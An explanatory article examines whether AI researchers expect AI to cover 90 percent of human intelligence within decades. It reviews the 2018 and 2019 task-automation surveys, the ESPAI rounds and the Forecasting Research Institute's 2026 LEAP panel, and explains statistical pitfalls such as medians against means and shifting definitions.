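# Do researchers expect AI to cover 90 percent of human intelligence within decades? The survey evidence

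## What does the 90 percent claim mean, and has any survey asked it?

Surveys of researchers are one of the main sources of evidence on how soon artificial intelligence (AI) might match human abilities. Donald Michie ran the first in 1972, polling people at a lecture series at University College London. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 such surveys. The organisers ask for dates and probabilities, and other people then summarise the answers in a sentence. One such summary is that many researchers expect AI systems to cover roughly 90 percent of human intelligence within a few decades.

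No survey appears to have included a question on whether AI will cover 90 percent of human intelligence within decades. Searches of the web, the news and research preprints found no survey question about a share of human intelligence in those words. They also found no earlier source for the wording, so the origin of the claim is unknown.

The surveys closest to this claim asked about paid tasks rather than human intelligence. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey in which the median forecast was a 50 percent chance that, within 25 years, AI systems would be able to do 90 percent of the tasks people are paid to do. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2060.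 A 50 percent chance is considerably weaker than what most people mean by "expect".

### What the claim leaves open

Checking the claim requires knowing how many researchers hold the view, how confident they are, what share they expect AI to cover, what it is a share of, and when they expect AI to reach it. The claim gives a figure only for the share, 90 percent.

In ordinary English, to expect something is to think it likely, but survey reports often use "expect" for an even chance. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that, in a 2016 survey, Asian respondents expected machines to outdo workers at every task in 30 years and North Americans in 74, with both figures based on a 50 percent chance. In a later round, the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire asked respondents how many years it would be until they "expect" a 10 percent probability, so a researcher could answer "ten"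 while thinking the event very unlikely within ten years.

"AI systems" could mean many specialised programs that together cover 90 percent of human intelligence, or one program that covers it alone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about the two separately. "Cover" could mean that machines are able to do the work, or that employers use them for it. Most surveys tell respondents to consider only whether machines are able to do it.

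The deadline also moves if people repeat a forecast without saying when it was made. A 25-year forecast made in 2018 points to 2043, but someone who repeats it in 2026 as "within 25 years" moves the deadline to 2051.

### How a forecasting survey works

The largest series of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs with collaborators. For the 2023 round, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so most results are based on fewer than 2,778 people.

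One of the main questions is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which in these surveys means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10 percent, 50 percent and 90 percent (the fixed-probabilities format). The other half estimate the probability of HLMI by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away (the fixed-years format).

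Suppose a respondent in 2023 writes 5, 20 and 60 years for the 10, 50 and 90 percent points. She thinks HLMI has a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2028, a 50 percent chance by 2043 and a 90 percent chance by 2083. That leaves a one in ten chance that it will not have arrived by 2083.

The simpler of two common ways to combine many such answers into one is to take the median, the middle answer when all are put in order. If five people give 50 percent dates of 2030, 2040, 2050, 2090 and 2300, the median is 2050, but the average is 2102 because of one very late answer. If the last person changed 2300 to "never", the median would still be 2050. The median shows little about how far apart the answers are, and the five dates in this example span 270 years.

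The other way is to build an aggregate forecast, a single curve showing how the probability rises over the years. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, normally a gamma distribution, whose two parameters control its shape and how far it stretches into the future. Grace and colleagues then average everybody's curves, year by year. Zhang and colleagues instead take the median of each parameter and draw the resulting curve, partly because outliers affect it less. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a gamma curve always reaches 100 percent in the end, so neither method can represent a respondent who thinks the event may never happen. A single curve also hides disagreement, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends shading the middle half of the individual curves around it.

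The 2023 aggregate forecast puts the probability of HLMI at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047, so HLMI is as likely to arrive by 2047 as it is to arrive later or never. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* is a typical headline for this result. The word "could" makes it defensible, but the same forecast gives a 10 percent chance by 2027, so HLMI "could" arrive by then too. Between 2027 and 2047 the probability rises by two percentage points a year on average, which means HLMI has roughly a 2 percent chance of arriving in any particular year of that period, including 2047. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that readers should treat such numbers as "rough estimates".

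### Three things that "90 percent" can count

In reports on these surveys the figure 90 percent turns up with three different meanings.

The 90 percent can be a probability. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of experts about when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2075 as the median date for a 90 percent chance, which means the middle respondent was 90 percent confident that such machines would exist by then. It does not mean that 90 percent of the experts agreed, or that the machines could do 90 percent of professions, since the poll specified only "most".

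The 90 percent can also be a share of respondents. Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), by Max Roser, reports that 90 percent of the 356 people who gave complete answers to the HLMI question in the 2022 ESPAI gave a date within the next 100 years for an even chance of HLMI. That is a much weaker claim than 90 percent saying HLMI will arrive by then. In 2011, James Barrat and Ben Goertzel polled 60 people who had chosen to attend a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with broadly human-level ability). Almost 90 percent anticipated AGI before 2100, according to the *Timeline of AI timelines*.

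Lastly, the 90 percent can be a share of tasks, as in the threshold that Zhang and colleagues used. It is then part of the event's definition, and a respondent can give the event any probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the number twice in its definition of AGI, which has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the relevant tasks.

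The meanings are easy to confuse, and people who know the material well have done so. The World Economic Forum republished the Our World in Data article as Roser's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, with a few bullet points at the top. According to one of them, 90 percent of experts believe it is "plausible" that the AI transformation could happen within 100 years, though the text below still gives the even-chance dates. An abstract of Roser's *AI timelines* in an online bibliography describes 90 percent as "expecting it within the next 100 years". "Plausible" is weaker than an even chance, since somebody who put the odds at 30 percent might well use the word, and "expecting" sounds stronger.

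The Forecasting Research Institute made a different mistake with its own data. The institute runs a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of a "rapid" AI progress scenario by 2030. But the panelists had forecast what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick that scenario as the closest match to reality. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and that 23 percent of her colleagues would misjudge it as rapid, would answer 23 percent while giving the rapid scenario no chance. After a reader objected, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the scenario.

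Citations sometimes keep a survey's number but change what it refers to. *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human Mind* (Hurt, 2022) cites the published version of the 2016 survey for the view that people alive today have at least a 50 percent chance of seeing a "singularity", the point where technology irreversibly surpasses the capabilities of the human mind. The survey's respondents gave dates for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers, not for machines surpassing the human mind, and the first may or may not amount to the second.

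### Why intelligence has no percentage

A percentage has to be a percentage of some whole, and there is no agreed whole for intelligence. The psychologist Edwin Boring conceded this in 1923, when he wrote of the new mental tests that "intelligence is what the tests test". Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, quotes him and adds that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected 70-odd expert definitions of intelligence. Brock also argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. Even if Brock is wrong about that, the 90 percent claim has a problem, because intelligence could come in degrees and still lack a unit. IQ scores, for example, rank people against one another around an average that the test makers set at 100. The scale has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 90 does not have 90 percent of an average person's intelligence.

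The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI does not think or reason as people do, and that the field needs better ways to measure machine cognition. If she is right, we may learn much less from a machine's test score than from a person's.

### What researchers measure instead

Researchers who want a number have to count something else, and they have used four substitutes.

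Tasks are the most common unit. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used all the unique tasks that people currently do for pay, and explained to respondents that an AI system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. Zhang and colleagues took their tasks from O\*NET, a database of what workers do in a wide range of occupations. One can at least imagine checking off each task on such a list. But a list of paid tasks leaves out much of what people use their intelligence for, such as bringing up their own children or seeing that a friend is upset. It also includes physical work that few people would think of first as a sign of intelligence. The percentage also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If AI can do nine of a job's ten tasks and the tenth takes up half the working week, AI covers 90 percent of the job by number of tasks but 50 percent by working time.

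Occupations are a stricter measure than tasks, because AI covers an occupation only if it can do every task in it. If AI could do exactly 90 percent of the tasks in every occupation, it would cover 90 percent of tasks but no occupations. The ESPAI question about occupations uses the term "full automation of labor" (FAOL) for the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Even specialists can misread the term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the instruction to respondents was to "think feasibility, not adoption".

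Tested mental abilities come closest to the everyday meaning of intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes this approach, defining AGI by comparison with human cognition in a way that allows for a score. The score describes AI systems at the time of testing, so it is not a forecast. It also depends on which abilities the test makers include and how much weight they give to each.

The remaining substitute measure is progress so far. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they began working in it, then projected how long the rest would take at the same pace. A researcher who has spent ten years in computer vision and thinks the field has come a third of the way in that time would have 20 years to go. The median projection was 19 years. This is the only one of the four measures for which researchers directly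 estimated a fraction of the way to human level. In that respect it resembles the 90 percent claim, but the fraction covers only one area's progress since the respondent began working in it, and each respondent has to decide what counts as human level.

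## When did researchers expect AI to do 90 percent of human tasks?

In the two surveys closest to the 90 percent claim, respondents gave an even chance of AI reaching the milestone they were asked about by 2043 (the 2018 survey) and by 2060 (the 2019 survey). Both surveys are old for this field. According to Sarma and colleagues, expert forecasts have moved over the past five years from around mid-century towards the near term.

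### The 2018 conference survey

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached randomly chosen people at three AI conferences. Two were in Stockholm in July: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The third, in Prague in August, was about human-level AI and included the annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The researchers collected 406 email addresses, sent a survey link and up to two reminders, and received 203 responses, 164 of them complete. Of the complete responses, 119 came from people at the Stockholm conferences and 45 from people at the Prague conference, who gave earlier dates.

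AI counted as able to do one of the "unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do" if it could perform the task "at or above the level of a typical human". Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left "artificial general intelligence" and similar terms out of the questions, so respondents did not have to decide what those terms mean.

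A typical human cannot land an airliner or fill a tooth, so on a literal reading a machine could meet the standard for those tasks while being very bad at them. Most respondents presumably pictured a typical person who does the job for a living, but the wording does not require this.

Each respondent then gave dates for five scenarios. In three, any number of narrow AI systems can together do 50, 90 or 99 percent of human tasks. In the other two, one broadly capable system, a single algorithm, can do 90 or 99 percent of the tasks alone. (Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out a broadly capable system that does only 50 percent because they did not think it likely.) All five questions used the fixed-probabilities format. The table gives the median forecasts, with calendar years counted from the summer of 2018.

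| Scenario | 10 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent of tasks, narrow systems | 5 years (2023) | 10 years (2028) | 28.5 years (2047) |
| 90 percent of tasks, narrow systems | 10 years (2028) | 25 years (2043) | 50 years (2068) |
| 90 percent of tasks, one broadly capable system | 15 years (2033) | 32.5 years (2051) | 60 years (2078) |
| 99 percent of tasks, narrow systems | 25 years (2043) | 50 years (2068) | 99 years (2117) |
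| 99 percent of tasks, one broadly capable system | 30 years (2048) | 50 years (2068) | 100 years (2118) |

The median forecasts for AI doing 90 percent of human tasks range from a 10 percent chance by 2028 to a 90 percent chance by 2068. If a single system must do all the work, the date for a 50 percent chance is seven and a half years later. The aggregate forecast gives almost the same dates, 24.8 years away for narrow systems and 33.2 years away for one broadly capable system.

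The same people also estimated directly what percentage of human tasks AI would cover. Their median answers were 21.5 percent for 2018, 40 percent for 2023 and 60 percent for 2028. These answers don't quite match the table. A median of 60 percent for 2028 suggests that AI would pass 50 percent a couple of years earlier, but the table's median date for an even chance of 50 percent is 2028. The mismatch is small compared with the disagreement among respondents, whose answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that the answers had "minimal value for quantitative forecasting", though they saw some agreement that automation would advance a long way within ten years.

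Another part of the questionnaire gives more reason for caution about the long-range forecasts. Its last page showed a chart from the AI company OpenAI, according to which the computation used to train landmark AI systems had been doubling every three and a half months for six years. As a group, respondents gave this trend a better than 75 percent chance of continuing for another ten years. That would mean about 34 doublings, or growth by a factor of roughly 20 billion, which probably few of them had calculated.

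### The last tenth of the tasks

The median dates for narrow systems imply that AI will take 15 years to go from 50 to 90 percent of tasks and another 25 years to reach 99 percent. The first step covers 40 percentage points and the second only nine, so each point in the second takes about seven times as long. Respondents probably thought the last tasks would be by far the hardest.

Progress hardly slows if it is measured by the share of tasks that AI still cannot do. The expected share falls from 50 percent in 2028 to 10 percent in 2043, halving about every six and a half years, and then to 1 percent in 2068, halving about every seven and a half years. A respondent could arrive at such dates without believing in any special barrier near the end, simply by assuming that each decade of research removes a similar fraction of the remaining tasks. But if the pattern continued, AI would reach 99.9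 percent of tasks only in about 2093, and it would never quite reach all of them.

Either way, a threshold of 90 percent leaves out the tasks that respondents expected to take AI the longest. Someone who reads "90 percent" as "nearly everything" will expect AI to do nearly everything 25 years earlier than these respondents did.

It is unclear how reliable the 25-year gap is. It is the difference between two medians, which may come from different people. The medians are also suspiciously round. When people choose among 25, 50 and 100 years, the gaps between their answers will tend to be 25 or 50 years too. The gap also depends on the type of system and the probability level. For narrow systems, it is 15 years at the 10 percent level and 49 years at the 90 percent level. For one broadly capable system, the medians at the 50 percent level are only 17.5 years apart, although the gap in the aggregate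 forecast is 23 years.

The order of the questions may also have widened the gap. Respondents were asked about 50 percent of tasks on one page, 90 percent on the next and 99 percent on the last. When they reached the last page, they had just given a date for 90 percent, so it was natural to give a later one for 99.

### Respondents who in effect answered "never"

The questionnaire had no "never" option, but respondents could write any number of years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never", a limit they took from Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll. A few respondents confirmed in the comments that they had meant "never" when they wrote enormous numbers.

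Of the 164 people with complete responses, 15 (about 9 percent) gave such an answer at least once, and all 15 did so for both of the 99 percent scenarios. For 90 percent of tasks, eight did so for one broadly capable system and six (about 4 percent) for narrow systems. Five did so even for half of all tasks. These counts may overstate how many people rejected these scenarios outright, because a single answer above the limit was enough to be counted. They could include someone who expected an even chance within a century but thought the probability would never reach 90 percent.

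Nine people gave usable dates for narrow systems doing 90 percent of tasks but answered "never" for 99 percent. Although these nine are a small minority, their answers are the best evidence in the survey that some researchers see a real barrier within the last tenth of tasks.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues dropped the "never" answers before calculating medians and means, because a single true "never" would make a mean infinite. This makes the published dates slightly too early. The effect on the median is small. If six "never" answers were restored, the median would move three places later in the ranked list of answers, and for the 99 percent scenarios it would move seven or eight places. The mean cannot be corrected this way.

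### Why the mean is 65 years and the median 25

The median answer for when narrow systems would have an even chance of doing 90 percent of human tasks was 25 years, while the mean was 65. Someone could therefore truthfully report the average forecast as 2043 or 2083, depending on whether they wanted an early or a late date.

A few very late answers can make the mean much later than the median. If three people answer 10, 30 and 300 years, the median is 30 but the mean is about 113, which is far from all three answers. Forecasts of this kind nearly always have a long tail on the late side, because answers can't go below zero years but have no upper limit.

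The 2018 survey included answers of up to 5,000 years in its calculation. With about 158 people left after the "never" answers were removed, a single answer of 5,000 years would add about 32 years to the mean. Two such answers would more than explain the difference between 25 and 65, as would a larger number of answers of a few hundred years. It is impossible to tell from the published averages which explanation is right.

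The means are also inconsistent. The mean forecast for AI doing 90 percent of tasks was 65 years for narrow systems and 61 years for one broadly capable system. But if one system can do 90 percent of tasks alone, then AI systems can collectively do 90 percent of tasks, so the collective date can't be later. The 5,000-year limit is a likely cause. Someone who answered 4,000 years for narrow systems and 6,000 for a broadly capable one would raise the first mean but be excluded from the second. The medians, at 25 and 32.5 years, are in the right order.

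In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, twenty people estimated how many years it would take to reach a 90 percent chance that AI could routinely prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. The median was 45 years, but the mean was 3,067 because one person answered 60,000. Without that answer, the mean would have been about 70.

### What changed in the journal version

The figures so far come from the January 2019 preprint. The published article, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), keeps the main results, which are an even chance that AI could do 90 percent of human tasks in 25 years and 99 percent in 50. It rounds the share of tasks that AI could already do from 21.5 percent to 22.

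The article's abstract differs from the preprint in one number. It gives 15 years for a 10 percent chance of AI doing 99 percent of tasks, while the preprint gives 25 years for narrow systems and 30 for one broadly capable system. The abstract doesn't explain the difference. The preprint gives 15 years for one broadly capable system doing 90 percent of tasks, so somebody may have copied the wrong cell of the table, but the number could also come from a reanalysis of the data. Until that is clear, the preprint's figures are safer to cite for the 99 percent scenarios.

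The vocabulary changed more than the numbers did, from "transformative AI" in the preprint to "labor displacement" in the article. One of the article's highlights refers to a forecast of "90% labor displacement from AI", which most readers would take to mean that machines will have taken over 90 percent of the work people now do. Respondents had estimated when machines would be able to do the tasks, and people can go on doing a task for decades after it becomes possible to automate. Another highlight refers to AI systems that "outperform" humans at 90 percent of tasks, but the survey's standard was doing them at least as well as a typical human. The same highlight puts the chance of this at one in ten "this decade", which suggests 2030 in an article dated December 2020, but ten years from the survey is 2028.

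### The 2019 survey and its date of 2060

In September 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 people who had published at ICML or at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, the year before. A technical error had removed some questions from some questionnaires, so the researchers sent a corrected version in March 2020. Of the 524 people who responded, 214 skipped the forecasting questions, 12 gave forecasts that did not rise over time as cumulative probabilities must, and two entered unintelligible text instead of numbers. That left 296, of whom 289 provided the main forecast.

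Respondents forecast when "human-level machine intelligence" would arrive. Zhang and colleagues abbreviate both this and the "high-level machine intelligence" of the AI Impacts surveys as HLMI, but the human-level version is easier to reach. Machines must collectively be able to do "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks)" that matter to the economy better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. Respondents were to ignore any tasks in the O\*NET database that law or culture reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury. Unlike the AI Impacts definition, this one does not require machines to be cheaper than people.

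The aggregate forecast gives a 10 percent chance by 2034, 18 percent by 2040, 34 percent by 2050, 50 percent by 2060 and 90 percent by 2107. If "within a few decades" means within about 30 years, these researchers collectively put the odds at roughly two to one against AI doing 90 percent of human tasks in that time. When Zhang and colleagues combined the answers in other ways, the date for an even chance barely changed, though the early and late parts of the curve did.

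The 2060 date is 17 years later than the 2018 median for narrow systems, though both surveys used a threshold of about 90 percent of paid work and allowed any number of systems to share the tasks. Several differences between the surveys favor a later date in 2019. Zhang and colleagues required machines to beat the median paid worker, while Gruetzemacher and colleagues required them to match a typical human. Nobody in the 2019 sample came from a conference devoted to human-level AI. Half of the 2019 respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, which tends to produce later dates, while everyone in 2018 gave years for fixed probabilities. Nobody has worked out how much each difference contributes, so the 17-year gap is not evidence that researchers became more cautious between 2018 and 2019.

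A comparison with the 2016 ESPAI is more surprising. Respondents in that survey forecast the much stricter AI Impacts version of HLMI, which covers every task. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed those forecasts with the same method they had used on their own data and got an even chance by 2058. Measured from the time of each survey, that is 42 years for every task and 41 years for more than 90 percent of tasks. If the last tenth of tasks adds 25 years or more, as the 2018 answers suggest, the forecast for 90 percent should have been much earlier.

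One explanation is that respondents pay little attention to the percentage in a definition. The 2018 respondents saw 50, 90 and 99 percent one after another, so the difference was hard to miss. Respondents in 2016 and 2019 each saw only one definition, and may have answered a vaguer question about when AI will be roughly as good as people. If so, these forecasts depend less on the 90 percent figure than its precision suggests.

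Researchers may also have become more pessimistic by 2019, with the easier definition hiding the change. Zhang and colleagues could check this because they also wrote to the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They received 84 responses and could match 49 of them to usable answers from 2016. They gave this group the 2016 definition again to make the comparison fair, so these 49 people never answered the question about more than 90 percent of tasks. In the three years or so between the surveys, their date for an even chance of machines doing every task moved from 2062 to 2076.

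That would fit the idea of hidden pessimism, but the evidence is thin. The change in the combined forecast was not statistically significant, and it differed considerably between the two halves of the group. The 27 people who gave years for fixed probabilities hardly changed their minds. Their median for an even chance went from 47 years to 40, or from about 2063 to about 2059. The 22 people who gave probabilities for fixed years became much more doubtful, and their median probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22 percent to 10 percent. The date of 2076 therefore depends heavily on the answers of 22 people. Inattention to the percentage seems to me no better proven than pessimism as an explanation.

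### Paid tasks and human intelligence

Gruetzemacher and colleagues chose paid tasks because they wanted to know when AI might transform society, and the choice makes sense for that purpose. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) points out that AI that falls short of AGI may still have extreme and long-lasting effects. A society in which machines can do 90 percent of paid tasks would be very different from today's, whatever people thought of the machines' intelligence.

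Paid tasks are a poorer measure of intelligence because they leave out what people do unpaid and reflect which abilities are scarce. An ability that every adult has may earn no wage, even if it is hard to build into a machine.

The list also gives easy and hard tasks equal weight. If "unique tasks" means that each kind of task counts once, stamping the date on incoming letters counts as much as working out why a patient has a fever. AI could reach 90 percent by doing all the easy tasks and most of the moderately hard ones, even if the remaining 10 percent included most of what people admire in a clever colleague. Neither survey required the 90 percent to include any particular task.

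The choice of tasks matters even when studies use the same database. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET and found that AI models succeeded more than 70 percent of the time by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues' respondents had to consider all of O\*NET, including manual work. A machine without a body might reason as well as any human and still be unable to do 90 percent of those tasks.

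Forecasts about paid work are easy to mistake for forecasts about human ability. The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' paper describes HLMI as machines accomplishing "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently", but the people who gave the date of 2060 had forecast tasks from a database of occupations. Both surveys also allowed AI systems to reach the threshold collectively, so thousands of separate programs, each built for one task, could meet it even if none of them could learn a second.

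## What did experts say in 2026 about a 90 percent threshold?

The most recent expert forecast with a 90 percent threshold comes from the spring of 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about an AI system that beats leading professionals at 90 percent or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median forecast for when this would happen, if it does, was 2050. The two answers together imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050.

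### Who sits on the panel

LEAP has surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025, and the institute plans to run it for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, explain that they wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they drew up lists in four fields. The computer scientists were highly cited or had written top-rated papers at leading conferences. The economists included prominent figures from across the discipline as well as specialists in AI and technology. The industry experts had worked on leading models or at heavily funded AI companies, and the policy experts were research staff at think tanks and similar institutions. Invitees could also recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations.

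At least one of the first three surveys was completed by 339 experts: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Murphy and colleagues weight the four fields equally, so half of the "expert" forecast comes from economists and policy specialists, whom many people would not think of as AI researchers. This may matter less than it seems, since the four fields gave similar answers in those surveys.

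About 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters also answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters once finished in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They earned that record on questions about world politics, not on predicting when technologies will arrive decades ahead.

Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute adds prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued written explanations. Most earlier surveys of AI experts paid people the same amount regardless of accuracy. But an accuracy prize can do little to improve forecasts about 2050, because nobody can check them for decades.

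People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with using resources to improve the world, made up 14 percent of those invited but 28 percent of those who responded. Employees of the leading AI labs made up 18 percent of those invited but 8 percent of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to responses from overrepresented groups and more to those from underrepresented groups, and their main results hardly changed. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how exciting a person finds AI. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second rounds, then by 4 percent between the second and third.

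### What the system has to do

LEAP's Wave 8 survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The table compares the performance condition with those in the 2018 and 2019 surveys.

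| | 2018 survey | 2019 survey | LEAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that count | All paid tasks | All economically relevant tasks | Non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations |
| Where the 90 percent applies | To all tasks together | To all tasks together | To each occupation separately |
| Human standard | Match a typical human | Beat the median paid worker | Beat the 90th-percentile professional |
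| Number of AI systems | Many or one, in separate questions | Any number | One |

The system has to do better work than a 90th-percentile professional on 90 percent of tasks. The standard is based on how professionals performed in 2025, so it does not rise if AI helps people get better at their jobs.

The word "every" probably makes the definition harder to meet than either number does. Suppose a system easily passes in every desk job except psychotherapy by 2035, but doesn't pass in psychotherapy until 2060. Under this definition AGI arrives in 2060, even though the average share of tasks that AI can do across all the occupations might have passed 90 percent by 2035.

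The effect can be very large when there are many occupations. Suppose there are 300, and each has a 99 percent chance of being within AI's reach by some date. If the chances were independent, the probability that AI could do all 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. If a single advance put all of them within reach at once, the probability would be 99 percent. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and a careful panelist would have to estimate where.

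AI may never meet the 90 percent threshold in some occupations. It is hard to imagine, for example, what outperforming 90 percent of priests would mean. Zhang and colleagues told their respondents to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for humans, but the LEAP definition, as the institute summarises it, contains no such exception. Someone who reads that definition strictly could doubt that AGI will ever exist, yet still expect machines to be better than people at almost everything else.

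Other parts of the definition make it easier to meet. It leaves out occupations that are mainly physical, so an AI system can pass without being able to cook, nurse or lay bricks. This brings the definition closer to the everyday idea of intelligence than the 2018 and 2019 surveys were, but it also excludes a good deal of thinking, such as an electrician working out why a circuit keeps failing.

The cost limit is generous too. If a professional costs $60 an hour, the system can cost up to $300 for the equivalent work. At that price, few employers would buy it to save money. HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys has to be cheaper than human workers. The LEAP limit covers the cost of inference, the computation needed to run a finished model, but not the cost of training it.

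The system also has to be on sale, so the date could be delayed if a company kept a capable model to itself or a government blocked it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the next survey, in which the median expert gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

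The institute's summary of Wave 8 also gives a second definition, in a footnote to the words "AGI timelines". There, the forecast is for when a commercial system will first do better than the best humans at "the vast majority" of non-physical tasks. This definition replaces the 90th percentile with the best humans and 90 percent with "the vast majority". It sets no cost limit and does not require the system to pass in every occupation.

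The summary doesn't explain the discrepancy. Panelists more likely saw the longer definition, because it appears directly above the results and has the sort of detail that LEAP usually puts into its questions. The footnote looks more like a loose paraphrase. If panelists did answer the footnote's version, they were forecasting a threshold with no fixed percentage.

### From 2050 to a 40 percent chance

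The institute first asked panelists for the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked them for dates, assuming that this would happen. Panelists who doubted that AGI would arrive this century could therefore record how strongly they doubted it. The main forecasts from the 2018 and 2019 surveys largely omit such doubts.

The dates alone overstate how likely AGI is. The median expert's 50 percent chance by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which itself has an 80 percent chance. Multiplying the two gives a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The table shows the same calculation for the other dates.

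| Date | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25 percent | About 20 percent |
| By 2050 | 50 percent | About 40 percent |
| By 2065 | 75 percent | About 60 percent |
| Before 2100 | 100 percent | 80 percent |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the figure in the middle column reaches 62.5 percent, which is halfway between the entries for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those years, this happens in about 2057 or 2058. In its heading for these results, the institute refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Most readers would take that to mean an even chance by 2050, which is seven or eight years earlier than the date calculated here.

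If "a few decades" means 30 years from the survey, the median expert's forecast implies about a 48 percent chance of AGI in this sense by 2056. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance before 2100, but their median year was 2047, which makes their overall chance about 40 percent by that year. In LEAP's first three surveys, superforecasters had generally expected slightly less progress than the experts.

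These overall chances are approximate because the two medians multiplied to get them may come from different experts. For example, suppose three experts give AGI a 95, 80 and 40 percent chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive by then, they give it a 20, 60 and 50 percent chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, and their product is 40 percent. But the experts' own overall chances for 2050 are 19, 48 and 20 percent, with a median of 20 percent.

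That example is deliberately awkward. If the experts rank in the same order by how confident they are that AGI will arrive and by how soon they expect it, multiplying the medians gives exactly the right answer. The two rankings are plausibly similar, since optimism about AI would tend to affect both answers, so the true figure for 2050 is probably not far from 40 percent. The institute could calculate it by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

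Every panelist's answer also counts equally toward the conditional dates, however likely that panelist thinks AGI is. A panelist who sees a 5 percent chance of AGI this century still has to name a year, and she may not have thought hard about a future she considers so unlikely.

LEAP usually asks each panelist for three values, with a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance that the outcome will be lower, and reports the median answer for each. If the institute did the same here, the range from 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure a typical expert is, but not how much the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty accounted for 49 percent of the total variation in the first three surveys and disagreement for 51 percent.

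Their example is a forecast of the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The typical expert's middle range ran from 9 to 28 percent. When the researchers combined all the experts' distributions, the middle half ran from about 7 to 35 percent. A similar calculation for AGI would probably widen the range at both ends.

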